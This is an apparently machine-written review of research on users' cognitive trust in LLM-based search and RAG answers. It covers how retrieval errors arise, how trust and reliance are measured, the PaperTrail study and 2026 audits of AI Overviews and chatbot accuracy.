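# Users' cognitive trust in LLM-driven retrieval: the effects of transparency, reliability, tangibility and feedback

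## Cognitive trust and how LLM-driven retrieval works

In LLM-driven retrieval, a large language model (LLM) interprets the search query, selects or ranks the results, or writes an answer from them. An LLM is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Examples of LLM-driven retrieval include the AI summaries above Google's list of links, chatbots that search the web, and office assistants that draw on a company's own files. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026) reports that six in ten US adults read AI summaries at the top of search results. Pew's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, based on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 adults, reports that 53% of those who had come across the summaries had at least some trust in them, but 6% trusted them a lot.

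In psychology, cognitive trust is the judgement that a person or system is competent, reliable and predictable. Users of a search system base this judgement mainly on the page they see, but whether they are right depends mostly on earlier steps that the page does not show.

### From a question to a cited answer

Systems that write answers mostly use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first fetches documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a RAG system from parts that companies commonly use, tested it on thousands of questions and traced the wrong answers to their causes. Asked "Why is the Philippines typhoon prone?", the system answered geographical location, climate and topography. The reference answer is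 that the country faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form, and the collection included a passage with that fact.

Retrieval begins with the query, which Leung and colleagues' system compared with the collection much as the user had typed it. Commercial systems often do more. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners, AI Overviews and AI Mode may use "query fan-out", running several related searches for one question. This helps with questions that have more than one part. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies in two different years, every top-ranked passage concerned the same company. A system that searched for each company separately could have avoided this. Rewriting the query also carries a risk, because a badly chosen sub-question misdirects everything that follows. Unless the interface lists the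 searches, the user sees only the original question and the finished answer.

Before anyone asks a question, the system also cuts its documents into short passages, or chunks. The typhoon question went wrong at this step. One chunk attributed the Philippines' exposure to natural disasters to its location. The next began "In addition, the country faces the Pacific Ocean" and gave the 60% figure. Because the cut had separated "the country" from its name, the system gave this second chunk, which held the answer, a low score.

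The scores come from comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers. An embedding model, a type of neural network, converts the question and each chunk into vectors of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. To score a chunk, the system multiplies its vector by the question's vector entry by entry and adds up the products. With most models, every vector is scaled to length one, so the score ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest when the two vectors point the same way. The system returns the chunks with the highest scores as the search results.

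This method has a ceiling, as Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. Suppose a collection holds n documents and users might want any group of k of them. For every group there must be some query vector that scores all its members above all outsiders by a clear margin, written 2γ. It follows that the query vectors for two different groups lie at least 2γ apart, so one can draw a ball of radius γ around each of them without any two balls overlapping. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, which leaves room for at most (1 + 1/γ)^d balls. The number of possible groups, C(n, k), cannot be larger than that, and so:

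d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

With γ at 0.1, a collection of ten million documents requires at least 61 dimensions for groups of ten, which any current model has, and at least 4,257 for groups of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search usually runs on fewer than 1,000. The true requirement is higher than the bound. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the correct answers, without using any text, 100 documents in groups of two needed more than 18 dimensions, while the bound was 4.

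They also tested real models on a simple task. The collection was 50,000 short invented profiles of people and the things they like. Each of the 1,000 questions took the form "who likes X?" and had two correct profiles. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches keywords, scored almost perfectly, but it lost more than 89% of its score on a small version of the test in which synonyms replaced the original words. Geometry does not explain the whole failure, because the small version, with 46 profiles, fits into 12 dimensions in principle and the models still could not solve it. The theorem guarantees that some combinations of documents cannot be retrieved, but it does not predict which real questions will fail.

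A single document can also be unreachable. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes "hidden" documents whose vectors cannot be the nearest match to any query. Strictly, this is only possible when vectors differ in length. If all vectors have length one, each document is the best match for a query with the same vector, though people may never ask a question that produces that vector.

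All these failures matter for trust because the answer shows no sign of them. A reader of the typhoon answer cannot tell that chunk B existed. The answer is vague, but it is on topic and not false.

After the first search, many systems use a slower model to score each candidate passage against the question and reorder the list. Leung and colleagues' system found a passage giving the sentence of a defendant, H. Price, but dropped it at this step because it ranked below the cut-off. When asked whether H. Price or G. Torres had the longer sentence, the system answered Torres, with four years, although Price had received eight. The answer did mention that the context contained no sentence for Price, which gave careful readers a clue, but such clues depend on how the language model happens to word its answer.

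The system then puts the best passages into the text it passes to the language model. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts this as a separate point of failure, because the right passage can be found by the search and still be lost before it reaches the model. Fetching more passages is only a partial remedy, since the analysis found that better retrieval did not always bring better answers. One explanation it offers is that extra passages make the right one harder to find and use.

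Finally, the language model writes the answer. It can invent facts. When Leung and colleagues asked for a patient's medical history, the model reported a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the records. More often in their tests, it had the right passage but misread it, for instance by mixing up two defendants' cases. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) looked for the cause inside the model by mapping which parts of the input influenced the output. In correct answers, the question guided how the model combined evidence over many steps of processing, whereas in wrong answers the retrieved text had a strong but shallow influence.

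The share of errors from each step depends on the test. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) analysed the errors of a system that searches repeatedly and attributed 32.5% to failure to find the documents and 31.0% to flawed writing despite having the right evidence. Leung and colleagues classified 377 wrong answers by hand, according to the earliest step that failed. They traced 161 to retrieval, 93 to writing, 77 to chunking and 46 to reordering, so three quarters of the errors occurred before the model began writing. An automatic classifier, which agreed with the human labels 57.8% of the time, attributed more of the same errors (122) to writing. Even so, on the full set of 832 errors, it attributed only 34 to the model inventing information, the failure that gets the most public attention. These figures come from a system not tuned for the test. Cutting the text at sentence boundaries and fetching more chunks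 reduced the 832 errors to 534.

Many systems attach citations to the answer, and these are the one part of the process that users can check directly, by opening the link and seeing whether the source supports the sentence. But this tests only what the answer contains. If the typhoon answer had cited the passage it drew on, the citation would have been accurate, since that passage does give location as the cause, and a diligent user would have become more confident in an answer that had missed the point. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, write that RAG systems do not indicate low confidence or known limitations, whether these come from incomplete retrieval or faulty writing.

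### Cognitive trust, emotional trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The distinction between cognitive and emotional trust comes from the psychologist Daniel McAllister's research on colleagues at work, which separated confidence in a co-worker's competence and reliability from the bond of care between people. *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to LLMs, defining cognitive trust as a reasoned judgement of an LLM's competence, reliability and consistency, and emotional trust as feeling assured or supported by it. The researchers wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 1,000 people in the United States. Among those who had used LLMs, the answers fell into two groups that matched the two kinds of trust. However, the groups correlated at 0.77, meaning that people who had one kind of trust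 mostly had the other, and some of the statistical tests favoured a single factor. The researchers also labelled the cognitive group "reliance on LLMs", which is confusing because reliance is a behaviour and the questionnaire measured attitudes.

Definitions of cognitive trust vary slightly. Acharya (2022), writing on recommender systems, counts benevolence and integrity as part of it alongside competence, and defines emotional trust as how secure and comfortable a person feels when depending on the system. Komiak and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption*, studied software that recommends products to shoppers. When the software helped shoppers make their own decision, cognitive trust raised their intention to use it both directly and through emotional trust. When shoppers were to hand the decision over, cognitive trust worked only through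 emotional trust. If the same holds for search, emotional trust should matter more when a system gives a finished answer than when it lists links, though a 2006 study of intentions to adopt shopping software is weak evidence for that.

It is hard to say what benevolence would mean in a search engine. Pawlick-Potts (2022), in *Is anybody in there?*, uses this point to object to the idea of cognitive trust. If trusting a system only means estimating how likely it is to perform, then trust is no different from relying on a chair, and nobody feels betrayed when a chair breaks. On this view, trust involves a belief in the other party's goodwill. Software has no goodwill, but people who search with Google sometimes talk as if it did, and once they do, they stop checking its results. Pawlick-Potts still concludes that librarians should want users to have cognitive trust, based on a critical assessment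 of the system. The objection is therefore best read as a warning that a high score on a trust questionnaire may reflect something other than an assessment of competence.

Recent experiments suggest that trust in LLMs depends mainly on how competent they seem. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied how competent and how warm an LLM appeared. Both raised trust, but competence had a much larger effect, most of it between the lowest and middle levels. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust after people had talked with an AI system, and only trust in its competence predicted whether they followed it. That link was weak (coefficient 0.209, p = 0.04). In every version of the system, however warm or personal, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approval to rejection after the conversation.

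Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves trust, regardless of what users think of it. For RAG, it depends on how often the steps above go wrong for the kind of question being asked. Users can trust a system more or less than it deserves.

Reliance is what users do with an output: accept it, change it, check it or reject it. Accepting wrong outputs is over-reliance, and rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. Trust is calibrated when it matches how good the system is, both overall and from one output to the next, and researchers have several scales and formulas for measuring this match. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that people may have to rely on a system they think little of. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems, citing invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics,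 yet they used these systems heavily and seldom asked human experts, whom they thought highly of. They turned to AI because it was available at any hour and let them be anonymous and make mistakes in private, which are reasons unrelated to whether its answers are correct.

Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what users believe. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with LLMs, adds that a log shows what users type next but little of what they think or later decide. According to *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), which looks at people seeking health information, sensible reliance also depends on users' confidence in their own judgement, the task, and their alternatives. A patient who cannot check a medical answer may do better to consider whether to ask an LLM at all than to judge the answer itself.

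Usefulness is also distinct from trust. Łajewska and Balog give the example of a user who finds a well-organised summary handy for a quick overview but would trust it for an important decision only if it seemed factually sound.

### The Glikson and Woolley framework

Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley (2020), in *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 150 studies from two decades and sorted the influences on trust by whether they act on cognitive or on emotional trust. They linked five factors to cognitive trust:

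- Tangibility is how far people can perceive the system as a concrete thing. The review's evidence on it concerns physical presence, and for software any counterpart lies in what users can see and inspect.
- Transparency means showing users where a result came from, how the system found it or how sure the system is.
- Reliability means giving correct and consistent results over repeated use.
- Task characteristics are the features of the job, above all whether it calls for technical skill or for social judgement.
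- Immediacy behaviours are actions that make a system seem attentive and close to the user, such as responding to what a particular person needs or adapting to their habits.

The review appeared in the same year as the paper that named RAG and two years before ChatGPT, so it contains no studies of LLM search. Pawlick-Potts notes that the research it covers is most extensive on cognitive trust, especially in robots, and that laboratory studies found high initial trust in AI built into decision software. The five factors are still sensible things to test, but the effects the review found may not carry over to LLM search.

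Reliability is harder for users to judge in a RAG system than in a factory robot. People nearby see when a robot drops a part and can adjust their trust to how often it happens. When a RAG system misses a passage, the user still gets a fluent answer and may not notice the error. Users can therefore judge its reliability only by the errors they notice and whatever else they take as a sign of quality. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which people who mainly used chatbots were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several of them called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable".

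Transparency has also changed. In the older studies, it mostly meant explaining how a system reached a decision. A search answer can also show its sources, which an automated forecast usually cannot, and users can read them without understanding the software. Task characteristics matter in a new way because people now use the same search box for questions with a checkable answer, like the one about typhoons, and for requests such as photographs that convey loneliness, where the right result depends partly on the person asking.

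### Three meanings of feedback

Feedback is missing from the list of five, though it is common in research on trust in machines. Hoff and Bashir, as summarised by De Duro and colleagues, list it with transparency and predictability as factors that build trust in automation. "Feedback" can refer to three different flows of information, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

In research on automation, feedback usually means information that a machine gives its operator about what it is doing. In search, the equivalent is a list of the queries the system ran, or a note that it found nothing on part of the question. Such feedback is a form of transparency. For the typhoon question, it could have included the names of the passages the system used, but these would have helped only a user who already suspected that something was missing.

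Among people who build search engines, feedback tends to go the other way, from the user to the system, as when someone marks a result as irrelevant, rewords the question, picks the sources or edits the answer. Refinement is the general term for any way users can change what the system retrieved or wrote. A user who followed up with "Where do the typhoons that hit the Philippines form?" might well have retrieved the missing chunk, because the new question shares more words with it. A thumbs-down button counts as refinement only if pressing it changes the results, not if it just sends a report to the company.

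Social feedback is other users' ratings of a result, shown beside it like the stars next to a product in an online shop. Those users will usually have seen the same page and missed the same gaps. The typhoon answer could well get a hundred approving ratings despite its gaps, because it reads well and nothing in it is wrong.

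## How calibrated trust is measured

To judge whether users' trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with how good the system is, because approving ratings show only that people trusted an answer, not whether they were right to. Researchers usually assess the system by checking its answers against known correct ones, which works only for questions that have a right answer. They measure trust with questionnaires or by observing what people do with the answers.

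### Questionnaires

Many studies of trust in AI use the Trust in Automation Scale, a questionnaire written for older machines that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000. It has 12 statements, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am wary of the system", which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale on a range of AI applications and found it valid and reliable, meaning that it captures the attitude its designers had in mind and gives consistent scores. A scale can do both without showing whether people's trust is justified.

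Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor's human-computer trust scale, also from 2000, comes closer to the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduces its 25 items, five for each of five parts:

- Perceived reliability, for example "The system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times."
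- Perceived technical competence, for example "The system correctly uses the information I enter."
- Perceived understandability, for example "It is easy to follow what the system does."
- Faith, for example "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself."
- Personal attachment, for example "I feel a sense of attachment to using the system."

Faith and personal attachment make up the emotional side of the scale. According to Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short summary of the method, they are the strongest indicators of trust, though nobody had yet reported a full validation. Some of the competence items require knowledge that search users lack. One states that the system "makes use of all the knowledge and information available to it", which readers of the typhoon answer could not judge. Consistency is easier to judge, since a user can ask the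 same question twice.

De Duro and colleagues wrote the Trust-In-LLMs Index (TILLMI), a questionnaire, specifically for LLMs. They started with four items on emotional trust and four on cognitive trust, and kept three of each. The emotional items cover dismay at losing access to an LLM, confidence that it will respond caringly to worries about one's wellbeing, and time spent on improving prompts. The last looks more like a habit than a feeling. The cognitive items are "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people", "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine", and a statement that careless work by LLMs does not make one's job harder.

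To validate the scale, De Duro and colleagues split the 521 participants who had used LLMs into two halves, using one to sort the items into groups and the other to test the grouping. A model with two kinds of trust fitted the test half well (the comparative fit index was 0.995, where 1 is perfect). Answers within each group were also consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.89 for the emotional items and 0.78 for the cognitive ones). But the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.94 in the test half, so a researcher using the scale would struggle to tell them apart. When sorting the items, the researchers had taken a correlation below 0.85 as a sign that the two were worth separating. They defend the distinction because the two parts relate differently to other traits. For example, people with more flexible thinking scored higher on the cognitive part only, though that correlation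 was only 0.07.

One of the two discarded items was the only one about misleading outputs: "LLMs perform the tasks mostly with competence and precision, without hallucinations" (invented facts). De Duro and colleagues call the item redundant and conclude that experience of misleading outputs is not a key part of cognitive trust in LLMs. Their data do not establish this. Their own test for redundancy flagged none of the eight items, and they removed this one because it was tied about equally to the emotional (0.40) and cognitive (0.43) groups of items, when they wanted items that belonged clearly to one. The item also asks for an opinion about accuracy, not whether an LLM has ever misled the person. The researchers add that the result does not mean people ignore hallucinations, but the finished scale contains no item about factual errors, so it is an odd choice for judging whether trust in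 a search system is deserved.

Agreeing with the item about the last word raises a person's trust score, although someone who always keeps the last word may be checking everything. De Duro and colleagues suspect that people responded to the item's opening clause about trusting the results and paid less attention to the rest.

Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues argue in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* that all these questionnaires measure willingness to rely on a system, not the judgement that it deserves trust. Their own scale measures only that judgement, by asking users to rate their main LLM on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law. Among 752 users in the UK, the eight ratings formed a single dimension. People who found their LLM truthful also tended to think it protected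 their privacy, which they can hardly have checked, so the score may reflect a general impression more than eight separate assessments.

With so many scales in use, scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Decoding Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Aquilino, Di Dio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 questionnaire studies and found that both the definitions and the measures of trust varied widely. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveyed 83 papers with experiments and found that researchers often did not build a definition of trust into their design. In the survey's account, trust requires that people expect a good outcome and are vulnerable if it fails, so an experiment without vulnerability may measure something else. For instance, someone who looks up trivia for a fixed fee loses nothing by believing a wrong answer.

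A questionnaire gives one score for a whole system, but a user may be right to trust one answer and wrong to trust the next. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, therefore asked 418 people in the UK to rate individual predictions from an AI system that looks for skin cancer in images. Each participant saw 15 predictions and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each one, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The researchers measured calibration as the distance between these ratings and the system's actual performance.

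Participants barely distinguished between the three questions, as their answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. Their average trust was 70 out of 100, which did not differ significantly from the accuracy of the predictions they had seen, but Ventura and colleagues suspect this match was a coincidence. It is also unclear why a trust rating of 70 should correspond to an accuracy of 70%. Even a real match between average trust and average accuracy would be weak evidence of calibration, as an example with accepted and rejected answers shows.

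### Behaviour and the two reliance rates

Observing behaviour avoids the problems of wording survey questions. Software can record much of what users do with an answer, such as accepting it, editing it, clicking on its sources or checking it elsewhere, but each action has several possible motives. People may accept an answer because they trust it or because little depends on it. They may edit it to correct an error or only to change the style, and they may click on a source out of doubt or interest in the topic. If they check an answer by asking a colleague, the software doesn't record it.

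Acceptance becomes informative when researchers know which answers were correct. They can then calculate two rates:

over-reliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance = correct answers rejected ÷ all correct answers

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct. User A accepts all of them. User B accepts 80 at random, on average 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. User C accepts 72 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. A right decision means accepting a correct answer or rejecting a wrong one.

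| User | Answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| B | 80 | 80% | 20% | 68 |
| C | 77 | 25% | 10% | 87 |

B accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, 80%, so B's choices don't show which answers are correct. C accepts 90% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones. If calibration only meant accepting as many answers as are correct, B would still be perfectly calibrated and C slightly too cautious. Psychologists call the ability to tell better outputs from worse ones resolution, a term that *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) lists alongside calibration in its review of theories of trust.

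B even does worse than A, who accepts everything blindly. A person who accepts a share a of the answers at random, from a system with accuracy p, makes the right decision in this share of cases:

ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)

When p is above one half, this rises with a, so people who cannot tell good answers from bad do best to accept them all. The calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is wrong for a question about the dose of a medicine. If accepting a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the harm is 20k for A and 16k + 16 for B, so B does better than A only if k is above 4. But then a user who rejects everything does better still, with a harm of 80. Matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy is therefore never the best policy for someone who chooses at random. C's harm is 5k + 8, which is lower than that of accepting or rejecting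 everything when k is between about 0.5 and 14.4.

Over-reliance is hard to measure precisely when a system makes few errors. With only 20 wrong answers, each one that a user accepts adds five percentage points to the rate, and a system that is right 98% of the time would give only two wrong answers in 100. Researchers can plant extra errors, but participants then use a worse system than people use in practice. Both rates also require every answer to be labeled correct or wrong, and the typhoon answer, which was true but missed the point, fits neither label.

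### Trust as checking less

Some philosophers link trust much more closely to behaviour and hold that trusting people means not monitoring them. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* starts from the fact that she cannot always guard her stamp collection and must sometimes leave it with others, presumably people she trusts. She later wrote that trust involves using supervision and audits sparingly. This view, known as anti-monitoring, appeals to researchers because they can count how often people check.

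*Trust or Check?* (2026), which models AI regulation with game theory, equates trust with checking less often and treats it as a rule of thumb for when checking is burdensome. Earlier models of this kind equated trust with adopting an AI system, so they could not distinguish adopters who check the system's work from those who don't. Ding and colleagues have applied the idea to search answers, expecting people who open the citations to trust the answer less.

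An office worker with ten minutes left to finish a report might doubt an AI answer but paste it in unchecked. If trust means checking less, this worker trusts the answer, although they would say they do not.

People decide whether to check an answer partly by how long checking takes. Suppose a user believes that an answer has a chance q of being wrong, that acting on a wrong answer would waste L minutes, and that a check takes c minutes and always catches an error. Checking is then worthwhile when qL is greater than c. If a wrong answer wastes 30 minutes, a user who thinks it has a 20% chance of being wrong should check when that takes less than 6 minutes, and a user who puts the chance at 5% should check only when it takes less than 1.5 minutes. If a check takes 3 minutes, only the first user checks, which reveals the difference in trust. If it takes 10 minutes, neither checks, and if it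 takes 30 seconds, both do, so a log of their checks looks the same for both users although their trust differs.

Anti-monitoring can therefore be used to compare trust only between people who have the same stakes and for whom checking takes the same time and effort. To find out whether the office worker trusted the answer, a researcher could give them another half an hour and see whether they use it to check. The measure also works only for people who use the answer, since someone who discards it does not check it either.

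*On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* describes anti-monitoring differently, as being unable to monitor whoever one trusts. By this description, the office worker is an ordinary case of trust, because they depend on something they cannot check. But whether people can check depends on their situation, whereas cognitive trust is a judgement about the system. The office worker judges the system unfavourably, so they rely on its answer without cognitive trust.

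*Trust or Check?* recommends that policymakers keep AI systems easy to check, so that users can calibrate their trust. If its model is right, an interface that makes errors easier to find should change how much people rely on the answers.

### The PaperTrail experiment

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built such an interface in *PaperTrail*, which they presented at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They recruited scientists and research engineers at NASA and analysed the results of 26, most of whom had 6 to 20 years of professional experience. Each participant edited two LLM-drafted texts of about 300 words. One compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism, as if the participant were the paper's author. The researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each text.

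While editing, participants could ask an LLM questions about the papers. The software gave the LLM the full papers instead of searching for passages, so the study tests how people handle an answer and its evidence, not how they cope with failed retrieval. Each participant used PaperTrail for one task and an ordinary citation interface for the other, and the researchers varied which came first.

In the ordinary interface, clicking a highlighted sentence in the LLM's answer showed the source passage word for word. PaperTrail split both the papers and the answer into individual claims and matched them. Clicking a claim in the answer showed the matching claim from the papers with its evidence. A side panel showed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out, each on a red card. A bar showed how many of the relevant claims the answer covered.

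The researchers also required every claim to make sense on its own, so a sentence beginning "the country faces the Pacific Ocean" would have been rewritten to name the Philippines. Such a display might have alerted a reader of the typhoon answer to the missing explanation.

After each task, participants rated their trust in the LLM on a seven-point questionnaire. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues compared the draft x with the participant's final text y. They counted the smallest number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, known as the Levenshtein distance (LD), and calculated:

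reliance = 1 − LD(x, y) / max(|x|, |y|)

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the two texts, not counting common words such as "the". An unchanged draft scores 1, and one in which the participant replaced 20 of 100 words scores 0.8.

Average trust was lower with PaperTrail (3.68) than with ordinary citations (4.22; p = 0.015, Cohen's d = 0.44). Reliance did not differ significantly (0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary citations; p = 0.313), and neither did participants' confidence in their edits and finished texts. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the LLM more also tended to edit less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail there was almost no such link (0.06).

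Participants clicked an average of 12.5 times with PaperTrail, compared with 8.3 times with the other interface. The paper calls this difference marginally significant, but its p-value of 0.137 is well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Extra clicks can also come from confusion as well as checking. Even a clear difference would not have measured trust in the anti-monitoring sense, because checking took different amounts of effort in the two interfaces.

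Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer several explanations for why people who trusted the LLM less did not edit more. Learning a crowded new interface may have distracted them from the writing, and participants did rate PaperTrail as less usable. They may also have trusted PaperTrail to warn them of problems, and so left unflagged text alone. Or PaperTrail may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out on average. The researchers add that people rely on quick judgements when checking takes effort. Nobody told participants whether their edits had improved the text, so they had no chance to learn when their doubts were worth acting on.

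More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time in their comments, and the system took about 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint", and said they spent less time checking than they otherwise would have. Another had not believed everything the LLM told them but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand".

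With 26 people, the PaperTrail study could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so it may have missed a modest change in editing. The researchers excluded another 12 people who had finished the study, some because they had rushed through each task in under ten minutes without using the interface's features. These may have been the people who relied on the LLM most. The participants all worked for one organisation and did not know the papers well. They used each interface only once, so they had no time to get used to PaperTrail.

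PaperTrail also depends on an LLM to find the claims. In tests against two existing collections, it found 62% and 88% of the listed claims, though the lower figure comes from a collection that a weaker LLM generated. When PaperTrail marked a claim as unsupported, users could not easily tell whether the answer was wrong or the matching had failed.

The measure of reliance also has a weakness, because it treats all edits alike. A participant who keeps every word of a 100-word draft and adds 100 words on what it left out scores 0.5, the same as someone who replaces half the draft. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not assess the quality of the finished texts, so they know roughly how much of the draft each participant accepted, but not how much of the accepted text was correct or how many edits removed errors. It is therefore also unclear whether the fall in trust brought it closer to what the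 LLM deserved or took it further away.

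## Reliability: how errors and inconsistent results change trust

Whether PaperTrail's users were right to trust the LLM less depends on how reliable it was. Reliability combines correctness and consistency, and a system can have one without the other. For example, a chatbot that gives last year's figure every day is consistent but wrong. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a new chatbot benchmark, scores the two separately. Staff at the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate. A handful changed over time, and some chatbots presented outdated information as current.

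### Errors that users miss

Because users judge a system by the errors they notice, the error rate they perceive can be far below the actual one:

perceived error rate = actual error rate × share of errors noticed

Suppose one system makes a false statement in 10% of its answers, and users notice half of these errors. Another leaves out something important in 30% of its answers, and users notice a tenth of these omissions. Users then notice failures in 5% of the first system's answers and 3% of the second's, so they will tend to trust the second more, although it fails three times as often.

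Users spot false statements more easily than missing documents because a false statement can contradict something they know, whereas nothing shows them that a document is missing, as in the typhoon example.

Green, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches*, built a tool that uses an LLM to match queries to datasets by meaning. They compared it with the keyword search of the Consumer Data Research Centre, a British data service, on 131 of the site's most common search terms. The new tool usually returned more datasets (a median of 30, against 7), but for the median term it returned only 54.6% of the datasets that the keyword search had found. For "employment", it listed four datasets, including a rental index, and left out both classifications of workplace areas that the keyword search had returned.

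Some omissions improved the results. For the query "maps", the new tool dropped two surveys that the keyword search had found only because the Money and Pensions Service abbreviates its name to MaPS. Green and colleagues checked only some of the results for relevance, so the 54.6% figure cannot be converted into an error rate. But someone using only the new tool could not have told the useful omissions from the harmful ones.

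Missing content also accounts for most of the errors in an audit of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions on 16–18 September 2026 and had an LLM grade the overviews against checklists that doctors had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Even in the accuracy score, 89% of the lost points were for something missing and 11% for something wrong. The checklists were designed for slightly longer chatbot replies, which probably lowered the completeness score.

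The same audit suggests that readers need to know what to look for to spot an error on the page. In a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed. But for 2,065 questions, the doctors had also listed specific false or harmful claims to avoid, a list that patients don't have. One example was advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of the overviews for these questions, 22.2% made at least one such claim, as did 28% of those that had passed the general check.

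Sometimes a system answers without searching. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers to mental health questions, found that OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, accessed through the developer interface, searched the web for only 50.3% of requests. Its answers to the rest still averaged more than 1,300 characters, and the only visible difference was that they had no citations.

### Error rates in 2026

Most recent audits check whether the cited page supports the answer, which is easier to automate than checking whether the answer is true. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google showed an overview for 7,583 of them. They used an LLM to split the overviews into 98,020 single claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Two people re-checked 100 of the LLM's verdicts and agreed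 with 98.

The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims, or about 1.4 of the 13 claims in an average overview. A cited page contradicted 2.7% of the claims. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while its source described a flight around the Moon without entering orbit. For another 1.4% of the claims, the sources conflicted with one another, and for 7.0%, no source mentioned the claim. The last figure may be too high, because the software could not read social media posts or text behind paywalls. Unsupported claims can also be true. The searches were mostly easy, since half concerned sport.

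Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support for health answers, estimating that the cited pages supported 56.7% of statements with citations (uncertainty range 45% to 69%). They also found that 20.8% of all statements were factual but had no citation. Their questions were harder, averaging 44 words, and support was lower for the more complex ones. They also used different checking software, which was stricter than human judges, though the estimate corrects for this. The two audits therefore do not show that Google's overviews got worse between April and September.

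In the health audit, how well the sources supported an overview was unrelated to its accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored as well as those with them. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Google's model may write mainly from its training data, or may look for sources after writing the answer. Either way, the error rate for citations cannot be used to estimate how often answers are wrong.

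*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims made by systems that cite videos had no support in the cited video, depending on the subject and how strictly the auditors judged. Most of the unsupported claims added unverifiable details or overstated a conclusion, and few directly contradicted the video. Such errors are hard to spot, and users may have to watch a long video to check a claim.

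Questions about voting logistics usually have one right answer, so auditors can count wrong answers directly. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 14% of the chatbots' answers were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says it got comparable results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

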